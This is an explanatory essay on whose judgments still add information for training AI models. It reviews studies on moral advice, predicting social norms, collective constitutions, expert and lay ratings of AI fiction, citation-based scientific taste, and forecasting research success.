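A more serious worry is that a model's advice changes the values developers are trying to measure. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ChatGPT's advice swayed their answers even when it came without an argument. A rating given after reading such advice may partly repeat it and so add less information than one given beforehand.

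### When a model already knows the average

A model that can predict what people will say can make their ratings redundant, even if it has no moral expertise. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviors were in different places, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked models to predict the average rating for each of 555 scenarios. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings. Three later models beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of participants.

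The comparison somewhat favors the models, since they predicted the average while participants gave their own views. A participant with an unusual opinion counted as inaccurate. Still, if a developer wants to know the average American view of laughing at a job interview, one more American's rating will add little to the model's estimate.

Several more human ratings can help a lot where the model is wrong. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.73 out of 9 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.43. Each scenario had about 40 ratings and a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. The average of five people's ratings would have a standard error of about 0.9, small enough to reveal an error of 3.7 points. A second model might not reveal it, because the models' errors were correlated.

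Models are much worse at predicting how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared the predictions of four models with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half their real size. They were also poor at predicting which societies were more accepting of a given behavior, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between predicted and actual ratings. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper.

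Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. No model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models gave answers close to their predictions for the United States. The researchers can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Either way, a rating from Algeria is likely to add more information than another from the United States, at least about everyday norms.

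Knowing how people judge one another is not enough to know what they expect of an AI. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged different ways that one player in a game could divide money with another. They generally considered a division less appropriate when a language model made it than when a person did, although the most appropriate division was the same for both. Questions about how AI should behave are often new, so older writing about human conduct may be a poor guide.

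### Voting on values and checking the facts

Another objection is that people's value judgments depend on facts they may have wrong. Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the American economy. A rater who believes it would make millions of people stop working may prefer a discouraging answer. Trials of such payments can test that belief, but how much lost work is worth accepting to reduce poverty is a question of value. The rating combines the two, so a reward model may learn a factual error as if it were part of people's values.

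The error affects the rater's answer more than the values behind it. A rater who learned that few people would stop working might change their answer but care about work and poverty as much as before. A possible remedy is to ask people to rank outcomes or principles, then use experiments, experts or models to work out which action serves them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed something similar for government under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would decide how to measure a nation's welfare, and betting markets would forecast which policies would raise it.

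In Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, people write a list of principles in ordinary language, called a constitution, and a model judges which answers follow them. This spares people from assessing every answer, but it works only if the model applies the principles as people meant them.

### What a patient, a doctor and a model can each supply

Consider a patient deciding whether to take a blood thinner. Suppose that over five years the drug would prevent three strokes and cause six serious bleeds for every 100 people like this patient. Let w be the number of serious bleeds that the patient considers as bad as one stroke. If nothing else matters, the drug is worthwhile when

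3 × w > 6,

which means when w is greater than 2. A patient who fears disability and says that a stroke is three times as bad as a bleed should take it.

The patient is the authority on w. The patient also knows relevant facts that may be missing from the medical record, such as how often they forget their pills. A model can combine the results of many trials, estimate the risks for someone of the patient's age and history, and do the arithmetic. The doctor can examine the patient, notice that they have misunderstood what a serious bleed involves, and judge whether the trial figures apply.

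Suppose the doctor then finds a stomach ulcer that doubles the number of bleeds from six to 12. The drug is now worthwhile only if w is greater than 4, so the same patient, with the same values, should refuse it. If the patient had only approved the answer "take the drug", a developer could not have told whether they approved it because they feared strokes or because they didn't know about the ulcer.

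The doctor may also have an opinion about w, but medical training doesn't give them authority over it. MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, learned its weights from a professional ethicist instead of the patient. Schuster and Kilov explain that the ethicist rated how strongly each case involved four duties, including avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, and chose the right response. The program then learned to predict that ethicist's advice, but it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

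### Where facts and values don't separate

The patient's w is partly a prediction. Someone who has never had a stroke has to imagine living with the effects, and may misjudge how well they would adapt. People who have had one, and doctors who have treated many of them, can provide evidence about life afterward. That evidence should inform the patient's answer but can't replace it, because two people with the same accurate picture of a stroke may still weigh it differently.

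People also care about how an outcome comes about. A patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds may understand the odds of survival, and no ranking of health outcomes will capture the refusal. Choosing which outcomes to list is also a value judgment. Someone who includes deaths and strokes but leaves out months of depending on a relative has already decided that such dependence doesn't count.

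Principles avoid some of these problems but need interpretation. OpenAI publishes its principles for model behavior in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that readers could interpret a principle about fulfilling requests from across the opinion spectrum in many ways, and so rank the same answers differently. OpenAI applied the Spec using a model already trained on human preference data, so the model's interpretation of a principle can reflect values that people left out of the principle.

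### Collecting values in practice

In 2023, developers mostly collected judgments about values as if they were ordinary quality ratings. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that the field often treated values as stable and universal. Almost all of the work used crowd raters, and at least 13 papers relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing principles.

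*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of data for several of the preference studies, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. All spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. Participants described how an AI should behave in general, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many about values or controversial topics. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

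PRISM did not itself change a model, but *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used it to write a constitution, or set of principles. The paper combined PRISM participants' general statements with reasons that raters in another collection had given for their choices. The reasons matter because a choice can have many explanations. For example, one rater preferred the longer of two replies to a nonsense question because the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive, but the choice alone could suggest a preference for detail. Most people surveyed preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on standard tests, although the first put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

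*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest case of public input changing a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, an online discussion platform, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting principles. They found that it had lower bias on nine social dimensions and performed no worse on tasks. Lower bias doesn't show how faithfully the model followed the public's principles.

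OpenAI's 2025 exercise also involved about 1,000 people, this time in 19 countries. They ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts, and their rankings agreed with those of the model applying the Model Spec about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political and sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec and rejected or postponed others, but did not report how the changes affected its models' behavior. The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because participants never read the Spec and saw only prompts OpenAI had chosen.

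Participants also judged each case in isolation, while OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that a single conversation doesn't show, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation possible. This follows the division between values and facts, except that the reviewers who assessed the facts also made the final decision.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that the same participants had written and rated, such as "challenge sexist stereotypes". There were about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some contradicted each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion opposed religious commentary while another asked for the Islamic context. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of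 pairs. The criteria therefore capture shared views better than individual differences. The researchers scored existing models against the criteria but did not train a new one. The existing models generally met two of the four main criteria per prompt.

All of these methods can miss values that the available answers don't express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. They placed both on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range of the models' English answers, because those answers leaned heavily toward secular and self-expressive values.

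A grieving user who wants an answer that draws on their faith can't express that preference by choosing among four secular answers. Typical sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons, and their experiments suggest that models can learn a wider range of values from such data.

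### Information and the right to be heard

Someone collecting information efficiently stops asking when the answers become predictable. If 10,000 people hold the same view, the last 9,000 tell a developer almost nothing new about it, but in a vote each of them counts. Bell and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they reduced thousands of statements to a short constitution. For general principles, they grouped the statements to try to represent each set of values in proportion to its support, rather than only removing duplicates.

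Someone can also have useful information without having any special right to decide. An anthropologist may predict a village's views more accurately than most of its residents, but that doesn't entitle the anthropologist to vote there. Residents who are wrong about the facts still have a right to vote, and the appropriate response is to give them the correct facts and ask again.

Schuster and Kilov argue that collecting people's judgments is not enough to give them a real say. They imagine a public divided over whether past drug abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, voters can debate the policy beforehand and know how their votes will count. If they instead rate hundreds of cases and a model learns a policy from the ratings, none of them knows what policy they are supporting. Someone who dislikes the result then has no democratic reason to accept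 it.

They extend this criticism to both RLHF and constitutional AI. It seems stronger against RLHF, since people can read a written principle and argue about it before a model learns it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeated rounds of public drafting, testing and revision for national AI models, on the grounds that a public mandate gives such projects a legitimacy that companies lack. OpenAI's participants had no comparable power, since the company did not ask them to approve the final changes, which it lists as a limitation of the exercise.

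## Whose taste still tells a model something?

Taste is the ability to judge quality where no proof checker, test or measurement can decide. A referendum can settle a policy on organ waiting lists, but not whether a novel is good. Editors use taste to judge manuscripts, and scientists use it to choose problems to spend years on. It matters more as models improve, because a model that can produce thousands of competent stories or research proposals needs a standard for picking out the few worth having.

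### Liking and judging

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), partly accepts the view that "all sentiment is right". Someone who enjoys a poem can't be wrong about enjoying it, because the feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. But people don't treat all tastes as equal, since a reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem absurd. "I like it" reports a feeling and is an authority judgment, while "It is good" also implies that other attentive readers would find something in the work, and they may disagree.

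Hume illustrates the difference with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the others laugh at them. Someone later empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key is a gold label for only part of the verdict. It proves that both men had noticed something real, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of leather makes wine worse. A judgment of taste therefore combines noticing what is there, which is fact-tracking, with deciding how much it matters.

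Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though their skill would have been harder to prove. Developers who hire people to judge quality usually lack such proof. Hume would trust practiced judges, who have studied many works of a kind and examine each one more than once, and he would test them against works admired across nations and centuries. He takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard. New work has no such history, but a developer can check whether the judges agree with one another, though they may agree because they all had the same teachers.

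### What trained writers saw in machine prose

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared practiced and unpracticed readers of fiction. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of a real passage to recreate. The writers had no time limit and produced 150 excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same instructions and also produced 150 excerpts.

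The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's work. They bought the author's books, cut them into passages and had a model outline each passage. GPT-4o then learned to turn the outlines back into the author's prose. The researchers held back the passage that the writers had recreated, so GPT-4o couldn't have memorized it during fine-tuning.

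The judges were the same 28 writers, serving as experts, and 131 college-educated lay readers. No writer judged their own work. Each judge saw a human and an AI excerpt with the same content and didn't know which was which. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with the prompted models, but preferred the AI text in 62% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models. Lay readers preferred the AI text in both conditions.

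Judges also had to explain their choices by pointing to the excerpts. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, often saying that one excerpt was "easier to follow". If a passage moved them, they said so without analyzing how. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes largely the same experiment in more detail, with a larger panel of 516 lay readers. Its figures are less lopsided because they are based on individual choices instead of majority votes.

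| | Experts, prompted AI | Experts, fine-tuned AI | Lay readers, prompted AI | Lay readers, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI text for quality | 27% | 58% | 57% | 70% |
| Chose the AI text as closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Agreement on quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted AI follow from the paper's odds ratios. The ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning is the odds of choosing the AI text, 74 to 26, divided by the odds of choosing the human text, 26 to 74. It doesn't mean that eight experts chose the AI text for every one who chose the human text.

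### Did the experts' judgment run out?

One interpretation of the reversal is that the experts had information that training could use. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, and the more machine-like it rated an excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it. Stylistic features, especially the density of clichés, explained about 16% of that connection. Lay readers didn't penalize machine-like text. A reward model trained on lay judgments of quality would therefore have learned to rate the prompted models' prose as already slightly better than the writers', while one trained on the experts' judgments would have learned to penalize it.

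But the researchers trained the model on books, not on anyone's ratings. The experiment shows that more training could fix what the experts disliked, but not that their ratings would have been enough. Human taste entered the training through the choice of authors. Five doctoral students of English literature helped make that choice, and publishers and prize juries had singled out most of these authors long before.

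The other interpretation is that the experts' judgment was no longer useful once the model had improved. The detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, and clichés no longer explained the experts' choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred AI text. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

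The experts' agreement on quality suggests, though, that they could still tell good writing from bad, which is a different skill from telling human writing from machine writing. If they had been guessing, their agreement should have fallen sharply. Raw agreement between two experts instead rose from roughly 77% of pairs before fine-tuning to 84% after it, while two lay readers chose the same excerpt only slightly more than half the time. So even when the experts as a group only mildly favored the AI, they largely agreed about which excerpt in a particular pair was better. Preference rates alone can't show whether a model could have predicted those verdicts.

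Schooling may also explain some of the agreement. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's history of American writing programs, whose guiding slogan shifted from "Show, don't tell" to "Find your voice". Graduates of these programs may have learned to notice more in a text, like Hume's wine tasters, or to value the same things, or both. A jury of crime-fiction editors might agree just as closely but choose different texts. For a publisher who wants to sell to a wide public, lay readers' enjoyment is itself the goal.

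The test also covered only short passages written to an outline in someone else's style, so it provides little evidence about who can judge a plot or an original voice. All three models were old by the time the second paper appeared. Some of the writers responded to the news by deciding that the value of writing lies in the process and the author's intention. Blind raters can't apply that standard, because they don't know who wrote the text or why.

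### Citations as a record of taste

Experienced scientists leave a public record of the work they found worth building on, in the papers they cite. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses that record to train a model. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, measured by citations from later papers. It explicitly appeals to Hume's standard of taste, the joint verdict of qualified judges.

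The training set contained 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. No one had to recruit raters, because researchers had already supplied the labels by citing papers in their own work.

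On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 69.7% to 82.7%. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model without this training, scored 81.6%. That difference of 11 pairs could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because some of the test papers were already well known when it was trained. The 30-billion-parameter model did about as well, at 83.1%, on papers from 2025, which are newer than any in its training pairs.

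A strong general model could already predict most of what a smaller model learned from 720,341 human verdicts. Training on those verdicts might still have improved the stronger model too.

### Do citations measure taste?

Citations have some of the qualities Hume wanted. They come from people with experience in the field, accumulate over years and reflect many independent readings. A researcher who builds on a paper has usually thought about it longer than a paid rater would.

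However, people also cite a paper because they used its data, because everyone in a fashionable area cites it, or because they think it is wrong. In one example from the study, the judge correctly favored a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that algorithms stay relevant longer than data methods, which change quickly. That is a sensible way to forecast popularity, but it is little help in judging whether either paper is good.

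Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had learned general scientific judgment. Without further training, it picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference. It also picked the paper with the higher Altmetric score, which measures online attention, in 86.3% of pairs. They present both results as evidence that it had, but the Altmetric result could equally mean that it learned which papers get attention.

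Fame and fashion can't be the whole explanation. When Tong and colleagues matched pairs by author and institution, or by topic, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They acknowledge that these controls don't remove every bias and that some important papers receive few citations at first. A field can also overlook good work for decades, and the labels would then contain a shared bias.

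The researchers next used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train another model to propose research ideas. Three AI judges preferred the trained model's proposals to those it made before training in 81.5% of cases. When the reward model hadn't been trained on the citation data, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that data. Since the judges were AI models and nobody carried out the ideas, the experiment can't show whether either set of proposals would have led to better research.

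### Proposals and the papers people wrote

A citation judge chooses between ideas that people have already had. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *IdeaTaste* that coming up with good ideas is harder than choosing between them. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with the papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

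One measure compared the sources that proposals and papers cited. For the other, a model summarized each document under five headings, including the problem, the motivation and the proposed approach, and an AI judge checked which entries matched. Rare matches counted for more. If a share p of human papers had a match with another human paper under a heading, that heading received the weight

−log₂ p.

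In research on machine-learning systems, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another and 4% shared an approach. Matching an approach therefore counted for more, about 4.6 compared with about 1.8 for matching a problem.

Because people seldom duplicate one another, Zhong and colleagues scored the agents relative to how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of this human level for sources and 18% for ideas. They came closest on problems and motivations but seldom arrived at the same approach. For instance, one human paper dealt with models that activate only some of their parts at a time and lose time fetching the others from slower memory. The researchers retrained the component that selects the parts to reuse recent ones. One agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next. Another proposed the same solution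 as the human paper.

Ideas that differ from researchers' ideas aren't necessarily worse, and researchers had advantages in matching one another. Someone publishing in August 2026 could read papers from earlier that year, which the agents could not, and researchers hear about one another's projects at conferences. The measure also rewards conformity. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the test, matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

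The reviewers' judgments are therefore the more important part of the study. Eleven people with peer-review experience assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was only four points for presentation but 20 for the reviewers' forecast of whether the idea would succeed. The reviewers thought the proposals least likely to succeed were those that resembled no human paper, which counts against the hope that agents were finding good directions people had missed.

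The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the agents, because human ideas that fail in experiments mostly never become published papers. Reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written (and mistook 39% of the papers for AI work), so their suspicions may have affected their scores. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already outscored the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though it trailed them on feasibility and expected success, and only 16 of its proposals were reviewed. The study is good evidence that experienced reviewers can tell weak machine proposals from published work, but weaker evidence that they could still do so with proposals from the best models.

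### When two experts choose opposite projects

A community's average taste can hide sharp differences between its members. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the taste of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher made 25 choices between research proposals. The system learned from 15 of these choices and was tested on the other 10.

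The system scores every proposal on the same six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and represents taste mainly as the weight a person gives to each. It predicts that the researcher will prefer proposal A to proposal B when

w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … > 0,

where A₁ and B₁ are the proposals' scores on the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. Suppose A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, while B scores 3 and 5. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality gets 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and prefers A. One who weights them equally gets 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers B. They can agree completely about what each proposal is like and still choose differently. The system also adds rules for cases in which the value of a quality depends on the circumstances.

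Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, but learning from each person's choices hardly improved the system's predictions overall. A general version, which used no information about the individual, scored 0.680 on a measure that counts confident choices more. Adjusting the weights for each person gave 0.679, and adding personal rules raised the score to 0.693, a gain of about one more correct prediction across the 70 test choices.

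The general version could predict most of the seven researchers' choices without having learned from their preferences. It had learned instead from a panel of AI judges with access to the outcomes of earlier research. Showing GPT-5.5 a researcher's 15 choices worked much worse, scoring 0.479, in part because a prompted model can change its answer when the proposals swap places, and then it gets no credit. When Fan and colleagues replaced their general version with the citation judge from Tong and colleagues and personalized it the same way, the score was 0.644, only a few choices lower, so citations evidently also help a model predict individual taste.

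Fifteen choices may be too few to learn what is distinctive about a person. Some of the opposite choices may also have come from inconsistency, as when experts changed most of their scores for business proposals after three months. But to the extent the differences are real, an assistant that helps one scientist pick projects needs that scientist's own judgment.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

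Mathematics is the clearest example of how judgments of quality can matter after judgments of correctness have become unnecessary. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in the field. The medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that companies treat this as the goal, when it is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

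Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that mathematical understanding had advanced. The solution nearly always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and connecting with earlier work. In the best case, the result ended up in a textbook that a student could follow. A machine can solve a problem without adding to anyone's understanding, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof that nobody can explain. The medalists warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could even harm the field by using up the problems through which students and new ideas develop.

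If understanding is the goal, mathematicians can give at least two kinds of useful feedback. They can report whether a proof helped them understand why the theorem is true, which is partly testable because someone who understands a proof should be able to explain it or adapt it to a related problem. They can also use their taste to judge which theorems are worth understanding. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted by The Washington Post (2026), suggests that mathematicians' work may shift toward "judging the depth and significance of ideas".

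Experienced judges don't all want the same thing from mathematics. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Gowers, himself a Fields medalist, declined (*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, 2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026, is driven less by beauty than by solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

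In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding is relative and its standards change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can take in. Nguyen thinks machine proofs may usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. His argument counts against treating today's standard as a permanent gold label, but it leaves that decision to mathematicians.

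M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that the profession has long rewarded results. Departments count papers and citations when they hire, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what departments count. This also affects what a model can learn from the profession's records. The citation judge built by Tong and colleagues was most accurate in mathematics, at 89.7%, but a long machine proof of a famous theorem could collect thousands of citations before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

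## Can people judge what is plausible before it is tested?

A plausibility rating is a guess, made without checking, that a claim is true or that a plan will work. A mathematician who calls a conjecture promising may mean that it is probably true, which is a guess of this kind, or that a proof would be worth having, which is a matter of taste. Whether the conjecture is true doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

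Such a guess can feel like taste. An experienced researcher may sense that a proposal won't work without being able to fully explain why. The rating is still a fact-tracking judgment, because someone could carry out the proposal and prove the researcher wrong. But one result seldom shows how good the researcher's judgment is. If a plan they gave a 30% chance succeeds, they may still have been right about the odds. A rater is well calibrated if, over many plans, about 30% of those they rated at 30% succeed, and likewise for other probabilities.

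Plausibility ratings are attractive because testing is expensive. A reviewer can rate a research idea in minutes, while carrying it out may take weeks.

### A hundred hours per idea

The reviewers in the *IdeaTaste* study expected human research ideas to succeed more often than AI ideas, but nobody carried out either set. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid people to carry out ideas from their own earlier study, in which human experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed new ways of prompting language models. Before any of those ideas were carried out, expert reviewers had rated the AI's higher.

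Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, within topics the researchers had chosen. Twenty-four researchers received an AI idea and 19 received a human one. They spent an average of 103 hours programming and running the experiments, then each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts who didn't know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

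| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Of the four ratings, effectiveness is the closest to a pure judgment of plausibility. Before the experiments, reviewers guessed how well the method would work, and afterward they judged how well it had worked compared with existing methods.

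Before the experiments, the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead on all four scores, and on all four they fell significantly further than the human ideas afterward. The human ideas' lead after the experiments is less certain. It was significant on every score except novelty when Si and colleagues counted each review separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. When they counted each project once, none of the differences was significant. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

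The raters shared this bias. Random errors would largely have canceled out across 24 ideas, and general optimism would have inflated the human ideas' scores too. A reward model trained on the early scores would have learned to favor whatever made the AI ideas look effective.

The early scores also did little to predict which ideas within each group would turn out well. Early and late effectiveness scores correlated at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting early tended to be rated less exciting later. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects, and the true correlation for the AI ideas' effectiveness could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers would also have made any real correlation look weaker.

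Si and colleagues read the reviews to see what had changed. Early reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Later reviewers had results, and they also noticed weaknesses that had been there all along, such as missing comparisons with strong existing methods, heavy computing requirements and, in one AI idea, reliance on a dataset that doesn't exist.

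Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in full in a three-month project. Six involved recruiting people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main finding. Researchers spent somewhat less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours versus 113), but reviewers rated code quality and faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both.

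The later scores are also expert opinions, so they are an imperfect gold label, but they are much better informed than the early ones. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and a newer model might propose better ones, but that wouldn't make reviewers better at recognizing them.

### Picking the winner of two ideas

Choosing between two ideas should be easier than scoring one, and measured performance can show which choice was right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared on the same benchmarks (standard tests). The winner of each pair was the method that did better on more benchmarks. The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, and asked them to predict the winners of 45 pairs from descriptions that left out the results. The experts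 spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs of ideas, or 48.9%. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers was right on 29, or 64.4%. The test was somewhat harder for the AI system, which had to give the same answer with the two ideas in either order, while the experts answered once.

A sample of 45 pairs leaves a lot of room for luck. The usual 95% margin of error for the experts is

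1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) = 0.146,

which gives a range of 34% to 63%. The range for the system is 50% to 78%. Because both judged the same pairs, the fairest comparison looks only at pairs where one was right and the other wrong. The system's lead of seven pairs would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there was at most one pair that the experts got right and the system got wrong. Wen and colleagues don't report that number.

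The 45 pairs were also chosen to be hard. The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, and the experts might have done better on those too. So the result shows only that five experts voting together were unreliable on hard cases in their own field, not that experts are generally no better than a coin toss.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it. Coin tosses would be unlikely to produce a figure as high as the experts' over 45 pairs, so the experts did share some intuitions, but on these pairs those intuitions had no visible connection with which method won. The experts may have shared a preference for mathematically complex methods, since they were often wrong when the more mathematically complex method lost.

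Wen and colleagues also report a higher accuracy, 60.0%, when they keep only the most accurate expert on each topic, but they chose those experts using the same 45 pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69%, so 60% is not evidence that some experts had a skill the others lacked.

The system was later right on 21 of 33 unpublished pairs (63.6%, with a range of 47% to 80%). Most of the pairs were built from the projects in Si and colleagues' study. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so a simple rule such as "new ideas usually fail" might have done as well.

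A much smaller model can learn to make similar predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with eight billion parameters on most of them. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without such training. Random guesses would score about 25%, as in the test of the citation judge. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the task was closer to filling gaps in a known record than to predicting the future.

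On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained models scored at most 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Much of what the small model had learned must have been specific to language processing. One version also gave "more recent" as a reason for choosing an idea, though the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues did not test any people, so their study adds evidence about models but not about how they compare with experts.

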